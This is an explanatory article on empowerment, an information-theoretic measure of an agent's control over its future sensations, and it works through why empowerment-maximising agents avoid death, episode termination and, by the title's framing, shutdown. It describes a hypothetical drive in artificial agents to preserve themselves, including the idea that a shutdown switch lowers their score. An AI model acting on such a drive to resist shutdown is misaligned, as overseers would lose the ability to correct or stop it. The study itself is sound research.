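# Self-preservation in empowerment-seeking agents: death, episode termination and shutdown

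## What empowerment is and how an agent acts on it

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's possible actions can change what the agent will later sense. An agent is anything that acts on a world and senses it, such as an animal, a robot or a program. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced the measure in 2005, and researchers have since used it mainly to produce sensible behaviour in agents that have no task. Such agents tend to keep themselves alive and running, even without a penalty for dying, because empowerment is zero at death. Empowerment has therefore come up in discussions of whether a machine would resist shutdown. Whether an agent preserves itself in a given case depends on details of how empowerment is defined.

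### An organism without a task

Most adaptive systems need a designer to specify which situations are good. Simulated evolution uses a fitness function for this, and reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, uses a reward function. Each new task needs a new function. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, asked whether a single function could work for every task. Living things have a partial solution in homeostasis, which keeps variables such as body temperature or blood sugar within a range. The mechanism is the same across species, but evolution has to select the variables for each species.

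Evolution is also a poor way to learn to avoid death, because one wrong action can kill an animal, which then can't learn from the mistake. In *Empowerment*, a companion paper of the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv pointed out that populations are finite and often small, so feedback through death hardly seems enough to explain how well animals cope. They proposed that organisms might have a more immediate guide. It would have to be local, meaning that an organism could work it out from its own near future without knowing the whole world, and universal, meaning that it had the same form whatever the organism's body.

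The idea of empowerment draws on everyday cases. A bacterium does better with more sugar around it, a chimpanzee with higher status, and a person with more money in the bank, because each then has more options for what to do next. Players of the board game Othello improved a great deal once they discovered "mobility", the number of moves open to a player. Before empowerment was proposed, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster had already made it a maxim to act so as to increase the number of choices.

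Counting an agent's possible actions is too crude a measure of its control. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same sensor reading controls nothing, and an action with random results gives it little more control. Klyubin and colleagues count results as different only if the agent itself perceives the difference. Turning a page with the left hand therefore differs from turning it with the right if the agent feels its hands, but not if it sees only the page. Similarly, a neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but this control adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive the effect, directly or indirectly.

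The idea that organisms without specific goals behave as if they were maximising empowerment is still a hypothesis in biology. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stated it this way in *Empowerment*, a survey of the first eight years of work, and acknowledged that the evidence was not conclusive. An engineer can build an agent that maximises empowerment whether or not the hypothesis is true.

### From actions to bits

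The model is a loop in which, at each time step, the agent has a sensor reading, $S$, and takes an action, $A$. The action changes the state of the rest of the world, $R$, and the changed world produces the next reading. Klyubin and his co-authors treat the path from action to later reading as a communication channel, where the agent sends information by acting and receives it by sensing. Empowerment is the most information the agent could send to itself in this way.

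Making that exact takes three standard quantities. Entropy, $H(S)$, is the uncertainty about a reading before it arrives, in bits: one bit for a fair coin, two bits for four equally likely outcomes, zero for a certainty. Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty which disappears once one knows the action:

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

The mutual information $I(A;S)$ is large when the readings vary a lot and the actions account for the variation. It also depends on how often the agent uses each action, since an agent that always does the same thing sends no information, however good its equipment. Channel capacity removes this dependence because it is the maximum of $I(A;S)$ over all probability distributions $p(a)$ the agent could use.

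Suppose an agent can set a switch to either of two positions and see a lamp. If the lamp always follows the switch, the capacity is 1 bit. If the lamp is in the wrong state one time in ten, the capacity drops to about 0.53 bits. If it is wrong half the time, the capacity is zero, even though the lamp still goes on and off as much as before.

The version that matters for almost everything else looks several steps ahead. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define n-step empowerment as the capacity of the channel from a sequence of $n$ actions to the reading that follows the last of them. For an agent that starts in world state $r_t$ it is

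$$\mathfrak{E}_n(r_t) = \max_{p(a_t,\dots,a_{t+n-1})} I(A_t,\dots,A_{t+n-1};\, S_{t+n} \mid r_t)$$

The number $n$ is the horizon. The action sequences are open-loop, meaning the agent fixes the whole sequence at the start and doesn't adjust it to what it senses along the way. In a closed-loop version, later actions may depend on earlier readings. On a windy bridge, an agent following a fixed sequence drifts, while one that watches its feet can still choose where to end up. Salge and colleagues expected the difference to be small in most settings and used the open-loop form because it is far easier to compute. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, instead measure the capacity from a repertoire of reactive (closed-loop) policies to future states, arguing that this is what a reinforcement learner can actually do.

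In a deterministic world, empowerment can be calculated by hand. Each action sequence has exactly one result, so knowing the actions removes all uncertainty about the reading, and $H(S \mid A)$ is zero. The formula then reduces to the entropy of the reading, which is greatest when all reachable readings are equally likely. Empowerment is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can reach.

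An agent on an open grid can move one cell north, south, east or west, and has a sensor that reports its position. The four moves lead to four different readings, so its one-step empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent where it is, so there are three outcomes and its empowerment is about 1.58 bits. With walls on all four sides, there is one outcome and its empowerment is zero. A more limited sensor can also reduce empowerment. If the agent is on the open grid but its sensor reports only the row, moving east and moving west give the same reading, so three outcomes remain and its empowerment is again about 1.58 bits. Over two steps on the open grid, the agent with the full sensor has sixteen possible sequences of moves but only nine cells to end in, since many sequences lead to the same cell, so its empowerment is about 3.17 bits.

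In the original experiments, Klyubin and colleagues gave their agent a fifth action, doing nothing. The agent could then reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere on an empty grid. Then they added a box, without telling the agent that it mattered. If the box was fixed, it got in the way, and empowerment near it fell as low as 5.86 bits. If the agent could push the box and see it, empowerment nearby rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the same final position of the agent could now go with different positions of the box. If the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment was the same everywhere, as on the empty grid.

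Empowerment is harder to compute when outcomes are noisy. The usual method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts with equal probabilities for all action sequences and repeatedly moves probability towards the sequences whose results differ most from the average, until the empowerment value settles. The amount of computation grows quickly with the horizon, since five actions over ten steps give almost ten million sequences.

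The choice of horizon affects empowerment values as well as the computation needed. A pushable box six steps away has no effect on five-step empowerment. In a small world, a long horizon removes all differences between positions. For example, an agent that looks 100 steps ahead in a maze of 100 cells can reach every cell from every other, so each position has an empowerment of $\log_2 100$, about 6.6 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings too powerful to find any one situation better than another. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, found the same problem in a small grid world, where empowerment was mostly uniform at 32 steps. To address it, they add up the empowerment at every horizon, with smaller weights for the longer ones.

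Calculating empowerment requires knowing what each action sequence would lead to. An agent that scores its own situation gets this knowledge from its forward model. The model can be short-range and need not cover the whole world, but the score's accuracy depends on the model's. For example, an agent that wrongly believes a door is unlocked will count the rooms behind it as reachable. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which uses the true dynamics of the environment, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about those dynamics and is the only kind the agent can act on.

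### Scoring a state and choosing an action

The maximisation in the formula serves only to score a state, not to describe what the agent does. On the open grid, the distribution that achieves the 2 bits gives each move a probability of one quarter, so an agent that followed it would move at random. Klyubin and colleagues suggest imagining the agent with its controller removed and studying what the empty shell could do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which applies the measure to people, likewise uses the maximising distribution to score a state, not to predict how anyone will act.

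*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) illustrates the point with a cliff. An agent might prefer a state in which it can jump off, because the jump leads somewhere that no other action does. But it stays at the top, because it chooses actions by comparing the states they lead to, and at the bottom it would be broken or facing a laborious climb. This works only if its forward model predicts the fall correctly. If the footing is unreliable and the agent might fall by accident, the places with the highest empowerment are a little way back from the edge.

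The simplest rule for acting on the scores is greedy. For each available action, the agent works out which states might come next, computes the empowerment of each, and picks the action with the highest average:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathfrak{E}_n(r_{t+1}) \mid r_t, a\big]$$

Klyubin and colleagues tested this basic empowerment maximiser on a standard control problem, a cart with a pole hinged to its top. The agent could push the cart with 10 newtons in either direction. They calculated empowerment from the pole's angle over a horizon of ten steps. Empowerment is high when the pole is near upright and drops to zero once the pole leans past a critical angle, because no sequence of pushes can then change where it ends up. The greedy agent balanced the pole, although balancing was not part of its objective and it looked at most eleven steps ahead, one for the action it was choosing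 and ten for the empowerment calculation.

In the experiment, a pole leaning to one side while swinging back towards the vertical had about 0.07 bits more empowerment than an upright one. The agent never settled in such a state because its own pushes could not bring it there and hold it. Predicting behaviour therefore requires a map of empowerment as well as knowledge of which states the agent can reach from its current one and the rule by which it moves.

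A greedy agent will not accept a worse next state for the sake of a better one later. The common alternative is to maximise a sum over time,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, \mathfrak{E}_n(r_{t+1})\Big]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Schneider and colleagues do this by handing the empowerment of each state to an ordinary reinforcement learner as its reward. Ji and colleagues state the same kind of objective and train two policies for it, one that tries out skills from a given state to estimate how empowering that state is, and one that learns to travel to the states with high estimates.

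Suppose an agent is in a room where its empowerment is 3 bits. A narrow passage, two steps long with 1 bit at each step, leads to a hall where its empowerment is 5 bits. A greedy agent compares the room's 3 bits with the 1 bit at the next step and never leaves. An agent that maximises the discounted sum of empowerment crosses if $\gamma = 0.9$, because staying totals 30 and crossing totals 42.4. If $\gamma = 0.5$, the totals are 6 and 4, so it stays. The horizon sets how far ahead the agent looks when it computes the empowerment of a single state, while the discount factor sets how much the empowerment of later states counts in its plan. An agent can therefore combine a short horizon with a high discount factor, or the reverse.

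*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "empowerment maximisation" in a third sense, for a policy that visits states of high capacity and also learns to approach that capacity in its actual behaviour. These two aims can conflict. In a deterministic world, an agent that followed the capacity-achieving distribution exactly would jump off Salge and Polani's cliff as often as it took any other action with a distinct result.

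### Episodes and how they end

A sum over time depends on how many steps it includes. In reinforcement learning, training usually runs in episodes. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) describes how the agent begins in some starting state and repeats the cycle of action and feedback until the episode ends. An episode terminates when the agent reaches a terminal state, after which it can earn no more reward. With the cart and pole, the experimenter may declare the fall of the pole to be terminal. An episode is truncated when a time limit runs out though the agent could have continued, for example when the pole is still standing at step 500. An absorbing state is a state that no action can leave, such as death or permanent shutdown. It belongs to the world rather than the training schedule, and time goes on after the agent has entered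 it. A common convention in reinforcement learning is to treat a terminal state as an absorbing state in which every later reward is zero.

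## Why empowerment is zero at death and how the agent keeps away from it

When an agent is in an absorbing state, no action changes its situation. Its actions carry no information about its later sensor readings, so its empowerment is zero. This follows from the definition of empowerment and requires no reward, penalty or concept of death.

### The proof

One can write mutual information as an average over action sequences and readings:

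$$I(A;S) = \sum_a p(a) \sum_s p(s \mid a)\, \log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a)}{p(s)}, \qquad p(s) = \sum_a p(a)\, p(s \mid a)$$

Here $a$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, $s$ is the reading after the last of them, and the starting state is given. The fraction compares how likely a reading is after a particular sequence with how likely it is overall. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) uses the same expression, with an integral over readings, for systems described by continuous quantities such as angles and speeds.

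Suppose that from some state every action sequence leads to the same distribution of readings, $g(s)$. The overall probability $p(s)$ is then also $g(s)$, because the probabilities of the sequences add up to 1. The fraction equals 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the sum is zero. This holds for every distribution $p(a)$, so the maximum over those distributions is also zero.

The proof holds even if a dead agent's sensor shows random static, provided the static has the same distribution whatever the agent tries. It also holds for any horizon, because the agent never leaves an absorbing state. If an agent is only temporarily helpless, the horizon does matter. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that chooses 0 or 1 twice and sees a 0 until the end, when it learns whether its two choices differed. Its one-step empowerment at the start is zero, but its two-step empowerment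 is 1 bit.

Empowerment can't be lower than zero either. Single terms in the sum can be negative, since an action may make a reading less likely than usual, but their average can't be. The logarithm is a concave function, so the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), and therefore

$$-I(A;S) = \sum_{a,s} p(a)\,p(s \mid a)\, \log_2 \frac{p(s)}{p(s \mid a)} \;\le\; \log_2 \sum_{a,s} p(a)\,p(s) = 0$$

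If the agent gives every sequence nonzero probability, the two sides are equal only when all the sequences lead to the same distribution of readings. Empowerment is therefore zero in exactly the states where nothing the agent does affects what it senses. Death has the lowest possible empowerment, but so do several other states, such as being walled in on all sides or having a sensor that picks up only noise.

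In their survey, Salge and colleagues write that, from the empowerment perspective, vanishing empowerment "is equivalent to the agent's death", and that maximising empowerment gives an agent a natural drive to avoid death. "Equivalent" is too strong, because a walled-in agent also has zero empowerment but is alive. An empowerment maximiser would, however, be indifferent between dying and being permanently paralysed. Jung and colleagues give a small three-state example in which the absorbing state has zero empowerment at every horizon from one step to five, and they call absorbing states "dead" states. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker claim that zero empowerment follows if actions have no effect in a terminal state. These arguments all assume that death is an absorbing state. *Intrinsic motivation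 as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) objects, about a related kind of agent, that this assumption is a modelling choice.

Under the greedy rule, an action that is certain to kill the agent scores zero. The agent takes such an action only if every alternative also scores zero, or if its forward model is wrong about the result.

Unlike an empowerment maximiser, some kinds of agent need an explicit penalty for death, which a designer can set wrongly. One kind is an active-inference agent, which acts to bring about the observations that are preferred in its model. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) examines one that dies when its energy runs out and receives a fixed penalty for dying. With a penalty of 0, the agent ranks a nearly dead state above a fully fed one over a range of settings, so it is rewarded for starving. With a penalty of 100, it survives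 and still explores. The penalty that matches the preference against death elsewhere in the same model is about 1,382.

### A corridor with a pit

A small example shows how far the agent keeps from death. A corridor has seven cells, numbered 0 to 6. Cell 0 is a pit that the agent can't leave, and cell 6 ends at a wall. The agent can move left, stay or move right, and it senses which cell it is in. The world is deterministic, so its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells it can reach. Over two steps the values are:

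| Starting cell | Cells it can be in after two steps | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pit) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2.00 |
| 6 (wall) | 4, 5, 6 | 1.58 |

A greedy agent in cell 1 moves away from the pit to cell 2, because empowerment is 2.32 bits in cell 2, 2.00 in cell 1 and 0 in the pit. From cell 2 it stays or moves right, since cell 1 scores lower, so it never falls in.

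But the same agent also leaves cell 6, the safest place in the corridor, and moves to cell 5 and then to cell 4, towards the pit. Empowerment is 2.00 bits in cell 1, at the edge of the pit, and only 1.58 bits in cell 6, because the pit counts as one more place the agent could go. If a wall replaced the pit, the agent in cell 1 could reach only cells 1, 2 and 3, and its empowerment would also be 1.58 bits.

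Empowerment also doesn't measure how many of the agent's possible futures are fatal. Of the nine two-step sequences, four end in the pit from cell 1 and one does from cell 2, but the calculation counts the pit once in both cases. Cell 1 scores lower only because its fatal sequences leave fewer distinct results for the agent to choose from.

The three-state example of Jung and colleagues shows the same thing over longer horizons. In one state, the agent has two actions with different results, but many of the longer action sequences from there end in the absorbing state. If the agent used all sequences equally often, its effective number of choices would fall from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five steps. Its empowerment stays at 1 bit, or two effective choices, at every horizon, because the maximisation can give redundant sequences zero weight. An agent with a hundred action sequences that lead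 to death and one that leads to survival can therefore have as much empowerment as an agent with one of each.

How far the agent stays from the pit depends on its horizon. With one step, cells 1 to 5 all score 1.58 bits, so the agent has no reason to move away from the edge, though it still won't step into the pit. With three steps, the score has a single peak of 2.81 bits in cell 3, the middle of the corridor. With six or more steps, the agent can reach all seven cells from any cell outside the pit, so those cells all score 2.81 bits and the agent again has no reason to move away from the edge.

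Larger environments also show that empowerment measures options, not safety. Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a 5-by-5 grid. It was generally high in the centre and low in the corners, though nothing in the corners could harm the taxi. It was also higher near a waiting passenger, because the taxi had the extra option of picking the passenger up. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) studies a version based on skills, meaning learned ways of behaving, instead of fixed action sequences. On an open grid, the central states have the highest values, but when walls with narrow openings are added, the highest values move to the openings, which give access to both sides whether or not they are safe.

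Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that higher empowerment corresponds, "in expectation", to a greater ability to avoid terminal states. That may hold on average, since an agent with more options often has more ways to escape danger. But it doesn't hold in every state, as the corridor example shows. A designer who used empowerment as a safety score would rate the edge of the pit as safer than the corner.

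### Risk the agent cannot control

The agent in the corridor dies only if it walks into the pit. Other dangers, such as a falling rock, may kill it whatever it does, and this kind of death always lowers empowerment.

Let $q$ be the probability that the agent dies before the end of its horizon, and suppose that no action changes $q$. Suppose too that a dead agent always gets the same reading, and that a living agent never gets it. Information theorists call this an erasure channel, in which a message either gets through as usual or turns into a mark that reveals only the loss. Let $D$ record whether the agent has died. The reading already reveals $D$, so including $D$ alongside it adds nothing, and the chain rule for mutual information gives

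$$I(A;S) = I(A;S,D) = I(A;D) + I(A;S \mid D)$$

The term $I(A;D)$ is zero because the actions don't affect whether the agent dies. In the other term, the agent is dead with probability $q$, and its reading then carries no information about its actions. With probability $1-q$ it is alive, and the channel works as before. The factor $1-q$ is the same for every $p(a)$, so it carries through the maximisation:

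$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{risk}} = (1-q)\, \mathfrak{E}_{\text{no risk}}$$

An agent that would have 4 bits of empowerment if it were certain to survive therefore has 3 bits if it has a one-in-four chance of dying. The formula is a standard result in communication theory. *Mutual Information Bounds via Adjacency Events* (2015) gives it for a channel that carries a single 0 or 1, and *On the Capacity of Non-Coherent Network Coding* (2010) uses the same step for networks that lose data packets at random. The formula would also apply to an off switch that someone might press at any moment.

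A recurring danger reduces empowerment more over a longer horizon. With a 5 per cent chance of death at each step, the agent keeps 77 per cent of its empowerment over five steps but only 36 per cent over twenty.

The formula also determines how strongly the agent avoids death. Doubling the number of equally distinct results adds 1 bit. A greedy agent with 4 bits in a safe place would accept up to a 20 per cent chance of death to have 5 bits instead, because 80 per cent of 5 is 4. An agent with 1 bit would accept up to 50 per cent to have 2 bits, and an agent with 10 bits only about 9 per cent to have 11. The fewer options the agent has, the more it will risk for the same increase. It would accept some risk of any outcome, including death, for a large enough gain.

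An agent that sums its empowerment over time is more cautious about recurring risks, because it must survive each step to have any empowerment later. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would move from a place where it has 4 bits of empowerment per step to one where it has 5 only if the chance of dying in the new place were below about 2.4 per cent per step.

Uncontrolled risk also explains why an agent keeps back from an unreliable edge. Suppose the floor of cell 1 in the corridor is loose, and each time the agent acts from there it falls into the pit with probability $q$, whichever action it chose. It can still reach the pit with certainty by jumping in, but it now reaches cells 1, 2 and 3 with probability $1-q$ at best. The two-step empowerment of cell 1 becomes

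$$\log_2\!\left(1 + 3 \cdot 2^{-H(q)/(1-q)}\right)$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $q$. The value falls from 2.00 bits with a firm floor to 1.63 bits at $q = 0.1$ and 1.27 bits at $q = 0.25$. The erasure formula would give 1.80 and 1.50 bits. The true loss is larger because the agent gets the same reading whether it fell or jumped, so the reading no longer reveals what it chose.

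The other cells keep their values because, starting from them, the agent has to act from cell 1 only to reach the pit, and that move ends in the pit whether or not the floor gives way. The drop in empowerment from cell 2 to cell 1 therefore grows from 0.32 bits to 0.69 and then to 1.05. Once $q$ exceeds about 12 per cent, the edge scores lower than the safe corner. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* compares this effect with on-policy reinforcement learning, where an agent judges its actions by how it actually behaves, including random slips, and so learns to keep some distance from a cliff.

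The agent also avoids noise that isn't dangerous. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) point out in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that a place the agent has hardly explored can look noisy in its forward model. The agent then stays away, though it might discover by exploring that it has plenty of control there.

### The warning before death

In many systems, empowerment falls before death, as the agent becomes weaker, an accident becomes more likely or fewer of the agent's action sequences lead to survival. Without this earlier fall, the agent would have no warning until the last step. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* describes falling empowerment as an alert that the agent is moving towards destruction or loss of control.

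*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* proposes building such a warning into an artificial environment for future experiments. Every action would use energy, and below a critical level the agent's motors would become noisy or some actions would stop working. Either change reduces empowerment, so the agent should avoid low energy and return regularly to places where it can recharge, without any reward for doing so.

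Even a battery that works perfectly until it is empty can produce a gradient. Imagine an agent on a long line of cells that can move left, stay or move right, and has enough charge for three more actions. Reaching a charger refills the battery, and an agent already on the charger has a full one. Once the battery is empty, the sensor gives a blank reading wherever the agent has stopped. The agent's five-step empowerment depends on how far away the charger is:

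| Distance to charger | Possible readings after five steps | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 positions | 3.46 |
| 1 | 9 positions, or blank | 3.32 |
| 2 | 7 positions, or blank | 3.00 |
| 3 | 5 positions, or blank | 2.58 |
| 4 or more | blank | 0 |

The agent heads for the charger because the sooner it arrives, the more of its five steps it has left to use. Four cells away, it is still alive and can move, but its five-step empowerment is already zero because every five-step sequence ends with an empty battery. Its two-step empowerment is still 2.32 bits. An agent with a long horizon therefore has zero empowerment once it is doomed, just as it would if it were dead, while the empowerment of an agent with a short horizon has not yet fallen.

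The short horizon can cause the agent's death. When the battery is nearly full, every cell has an empowerment of 3.46 bits over five steps, so the agent has no reason to stay near the charger. It may wander so far that the charger is already out of range when an empty battery comes within its horizon. The gradual weakening that *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* proposes would help, because the agent would lose some control while it still had enough energy to get back.

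Jung and colleagues tested this kind of gradient on a simulated bicycle that falls over unless its rider steers or leans. They counted the bicycle as fallen once it tilted more than 12 degrees. It then stopped, and no action had any effect, so its empowerment was zero. Their agent was greedy, with five actions and a three-decision horizon, and had no instruction to stay upright. It kept the bicycle going for the full 20-second trial from a wide range of starting positions. When it failed, the bicycle was often already falling too fast for any action to save it.

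Jung and colleagues had to add random noise to the predicted motion in their experiment. In a continuous system without noise, different actions almost always lead to slightly different states, so nearly every living state has the maximum empowerment and the agent has no gradient to follow. Noise makes small differences in outcome indistinguishable. Too little noise leaves all the values near the maximum, and too much prevents the agent from telling its actions apart, so they found suitable levels for each task by trial and error. Empowerment at death is zero by definition at any noise level, but how early the agent reacts to danger depends partly on the designer's settings.

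## What has to be true of death for the result to hold

The proof that a dead agent has zero empowerment assumes only that nothing the agent does after death changes what it senses. To keep away from death, the agent also needs other options that score above zero, a score that falls before the last step, and a forward model that predicts the death. Small calculations show how each of these three conditions can fail.

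### Living agents with zero empowerment

An agent can lose control and still be alive, as the walled-in agent is, and some such agents will regain control. Vanishing empowerment is therefore not equivalent to death, contrary to the claim by Salge and colleagues.

Suppose an agent jumps off a roof and falls for six time steps into a net. It lands unharmed and can then walk one cell north, south, east or west per step. Its actions in the air don't affect the fall, so over three steps every action sequence ends at the same point and the agent's empowerment is zero. Over eight steps, it has two moves after landing and can end in any of nine cells, so its empowerment is 3.17 bits. An agent that looks only three steps ahead therefore scores this jump the same as a fatal one and avoids both.

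| State of the agent | Empowerment over 3 steps (bits) | Empowerment over 8 steps (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Falling into a net | 0 | 3.17 |
| Falling to its death | 0 | 0 |
| Permanently paralysed | 0 | 0 |
| Permanently paralysed, but able to blink and feel it | 1 | 1 |
| In a storm that never ends | 0 | 0 |

The storm blows the agent to one of nine cells at random on each step, whatever action it takes. After one step, the uncertainty about its position is $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits. Knowing the action removes none of that uncertainty, so empowerment is 3.17 − 3.17 = 0 bits, even though the agent is alive and its position keeps changing.

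One could instead equate death with zero empowerment at every horizon. The falling agent then no longer counts as dead, but the paralysed agent and the agent in the storm still do. Any prospect of recovery, however, gives an agent more empowerment than a dead one. For example, if the paralysis has a 10 per cent chance of lifting in time to give the agent 4 bits, and the agent can sense whether it has lifted, its empowerment is 0.4 bits.

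The confusion can affect what the agent does. Suppose it must choose between a lethal poison and a drug that knocks it out for ten steps. With a five-step horizon, both give zero empowerment, so a greedy agent has no reason to prefer either. A horizon that extends past the ten steps favours the drug, and so does summing empowerment over time, because the agent regains its options when it wakes up.

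### Several ways to die

A dead agent has zero empowerment, but an agent can still have a lot just before it dies. Suppose a program is flying an aircraft with a failed engine that will crash on the next step, and the program can choose which of 8 fields it crashes in. If the sensor reports the aircraft's position, the program has $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of empowerment. A program whose aircraft is safe in a hangar and can only taxi between two bays has 1 bit. A greedy agent that could choose between the two situations would choose the aircraft that is about to crash.

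Summing over time can correct this. The doomed program collects 3 bits once and nothing afterwards, while the one in the hangar collects 1 bit at every step, for a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$ bits, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The program in the hangar has the larger total if $\gamma$ is above two thirds.

A more direct remedy is to map all deaths to a single sensor reading. The doomed flight then has one possible outcome and zero bits, and the hangar still has 1 bit. This mapping has a physical basis, although it may seem to build in the concept of death that empowerment was supposed to do without. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe a terminal state as one in which the agent's sensors, policy and actuators no longer work, and a dead sensor gives the same blank reading wherever the wreck lies. The anomaly appears when a designer measures the agent's effect on the state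 of the world instead of on its own sensors. Salge and colleagues note that early empowerment research treated the two as the same.

In their own 2014 block world, deaths were distinguishable. The agent could die by touching lava, and the program compared the results of its 15-step action sequences only by the agent's location. A dead agent stayed where it was, so dying in eight different cells counted as eight results. The agent still had a reason to avoid a step that killed it at once, because it could then reach only one location. But the same scoring would rank an agent that was bound to die, but could do so in any of eight cells, above a safe agent that could reach only two.

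Even if every death produces the same sensor reading, dying is still one more outcome the agent can choose, so it adds to the agent's empowerment. An agent confined to one cell with a poison pill has two possible outcomes and therefore 1 bit of empowerment, the same as a safe agent that can choose between two cells.

Something similar happened in the block world with a choice that was irreversible but not fatal. One of the agents couldn't climb, so if it dug down it could never get back. It usually stayed on the surface, where it had nine positions, but its score still included the places below. Salge and colleagues mention a proposed variant called sustainable empowerment, which counts only the states from which the agent could return to its starting point. It would give the prisoner zero bits. In the seven-cell corridor with a pit at one end, it would lower the two-step score of the cell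 beside the pit from 2.00 to 1.58 bits, the same as the cell at the far wall. But it also ignores harmless places that the agent can't come back from, such as a hall behind a door that locks.

### Horizons that are too short or too long

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, each of which locks behind it. One leads to a hall of nine cells, where gas will kill the agent 20 steps after it enters. The other leads to a safe room of four cells. The agent can stay where it is or move one cell per step, and all deaths give the same reading. With a five-step horizon, empowerment is $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits in the hall and 2 bits in the room, so a greedy agent chooses the hall. Its empowerment stays at 3.17 bits for 15 steps, then drops to zero in every cell of the hall at once, and the agent cannot leave because the door is locked. With a horizon of 20 steps or more, empowerment in the hall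 would have been zero from the start.

Planning over a long period doesn't necessarily make up for a short empowerment horizon. An agent that sums its five-step empowerment with a discount factor of 0.9 gets 25.2 from the hall and 20 from the room, so it still enters the hall and dies. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are 44.4 and 200, so it chooses the room.

Christov-Moore and colleagues say that an agent has lost its "integrity" once it will reach a terminal state whatever it does. The agent loses its integrity when the hall door locks, but its five-step empowerment doesn't change until 15 steps later. They acknowledge that the time horizon strongly affects behaviour and suggest maximising empowerment at several scales.

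A horizon can also be too long. An agent with a battery that lasts 100 steps and can't be recharged has zero 100-step empowerment in every state. Under the greedy rule, it is indifferent between using its 100 steps and walking into a furnace. The same would be true of an animal that looked further ahead than it could possibly live. Adding up empowerment over all horizons, as Schneider and colleagues do, avoids the problem because empowerment at the shorter horizons is still positive.

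Only death that is certain has this effect. If the agent has a 5 per cent risk of dying at each step, it has a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving 100 steps, and a place that would give it 4 bits of empowerment without the risk gives it about 0.024 bits. That is more than zero, so the agent still prefers living to dying. In practice, though, small errors in the forward model or in the calculation could easily exceed this difference.

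Long horizons also cause a problem when the agent has to react to events. Suppose that on each step a gust comes from the left or the right with equal probability, and knocks the agent over for good unless it leans the correct way. An agent that feels the gust before it leans never falls. But empowerment is usually calculated over action sequences fixed in advance, and a fixed sequence has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten gusts. If the agent could do 4 bits' worth of other things with its hands while standing, its ten-step empowerment would be about 0.004 bits, almost as low as a dead agent's. Measuring capacity over reactive policies, as Ji and colleagues do, would give it the full 4 bits.

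### What the agent doesn't know about death

The agent acts on its forward model, so a fatal state affects its choices only if the model predicts that the state is fatal. Suppose the pit is in the middle cell of the seven-cell corridor, and the agent learned its model by walking on ordinary floor, so the model predicts that the pit will behave like floor. The three middle cells then all have a two-step score of 2.32 bits, and an agent beside the pit is as ready to step in as to stay put. The agent can't correct the model by falling in, because the fall kills it. It has to learn about pits in some other way, for example from its designer or by watching another agent fall.

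An untrained model that predicts the same readings for every action gives zero empowerment everywhere. All actions then tie, and if the agent breaks ties at random among left, stay and right, it has a one in three chance of stepping into a neighbouring pit. In the 2014 experiments, Salge and colleagues avoided these problems by giving their agent an exact model of the world. They wrote that research on how incomplete models affect empowerment was only just beginning.

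An agent may also have a correct model without knowing which state it is in. Suppose there are two rooms of nine cells, one of which contains a lethal gas, and the agent has no gas sensor. If it thinks each room is equally likely to be the deadly one, it scores both at half of 3.17 bits, or 1.58 bits, so it has no reason to leave the room with the gas.

A completely lost agent has no empowerment by its own estimate. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent on an endless grid, which has 2 bits if it knows its position. If it has no idea where it is, it can't predict the reading that any move will produce, so it has zero. Partial uncertainty falls in between, as with two buttons, one of which turns a lamp on and the other off. An agent that knows which is which has 1 bit, one that is 90 per cent sure has 0.53 bits, and one that is guessing has none. If the lamp is all the agent can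 affect, the guessing agent would expect to lose no empowerment by dying.

Better information about the starting state never lowers an agent's average empowerment, so an agent whose beliefs are vague but correct on average tends to underestimate its control. But an agent with a wrong model can overestimate its control without limit, and may conclude that it has full control in a state where it would be dead.

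### Death as disorder

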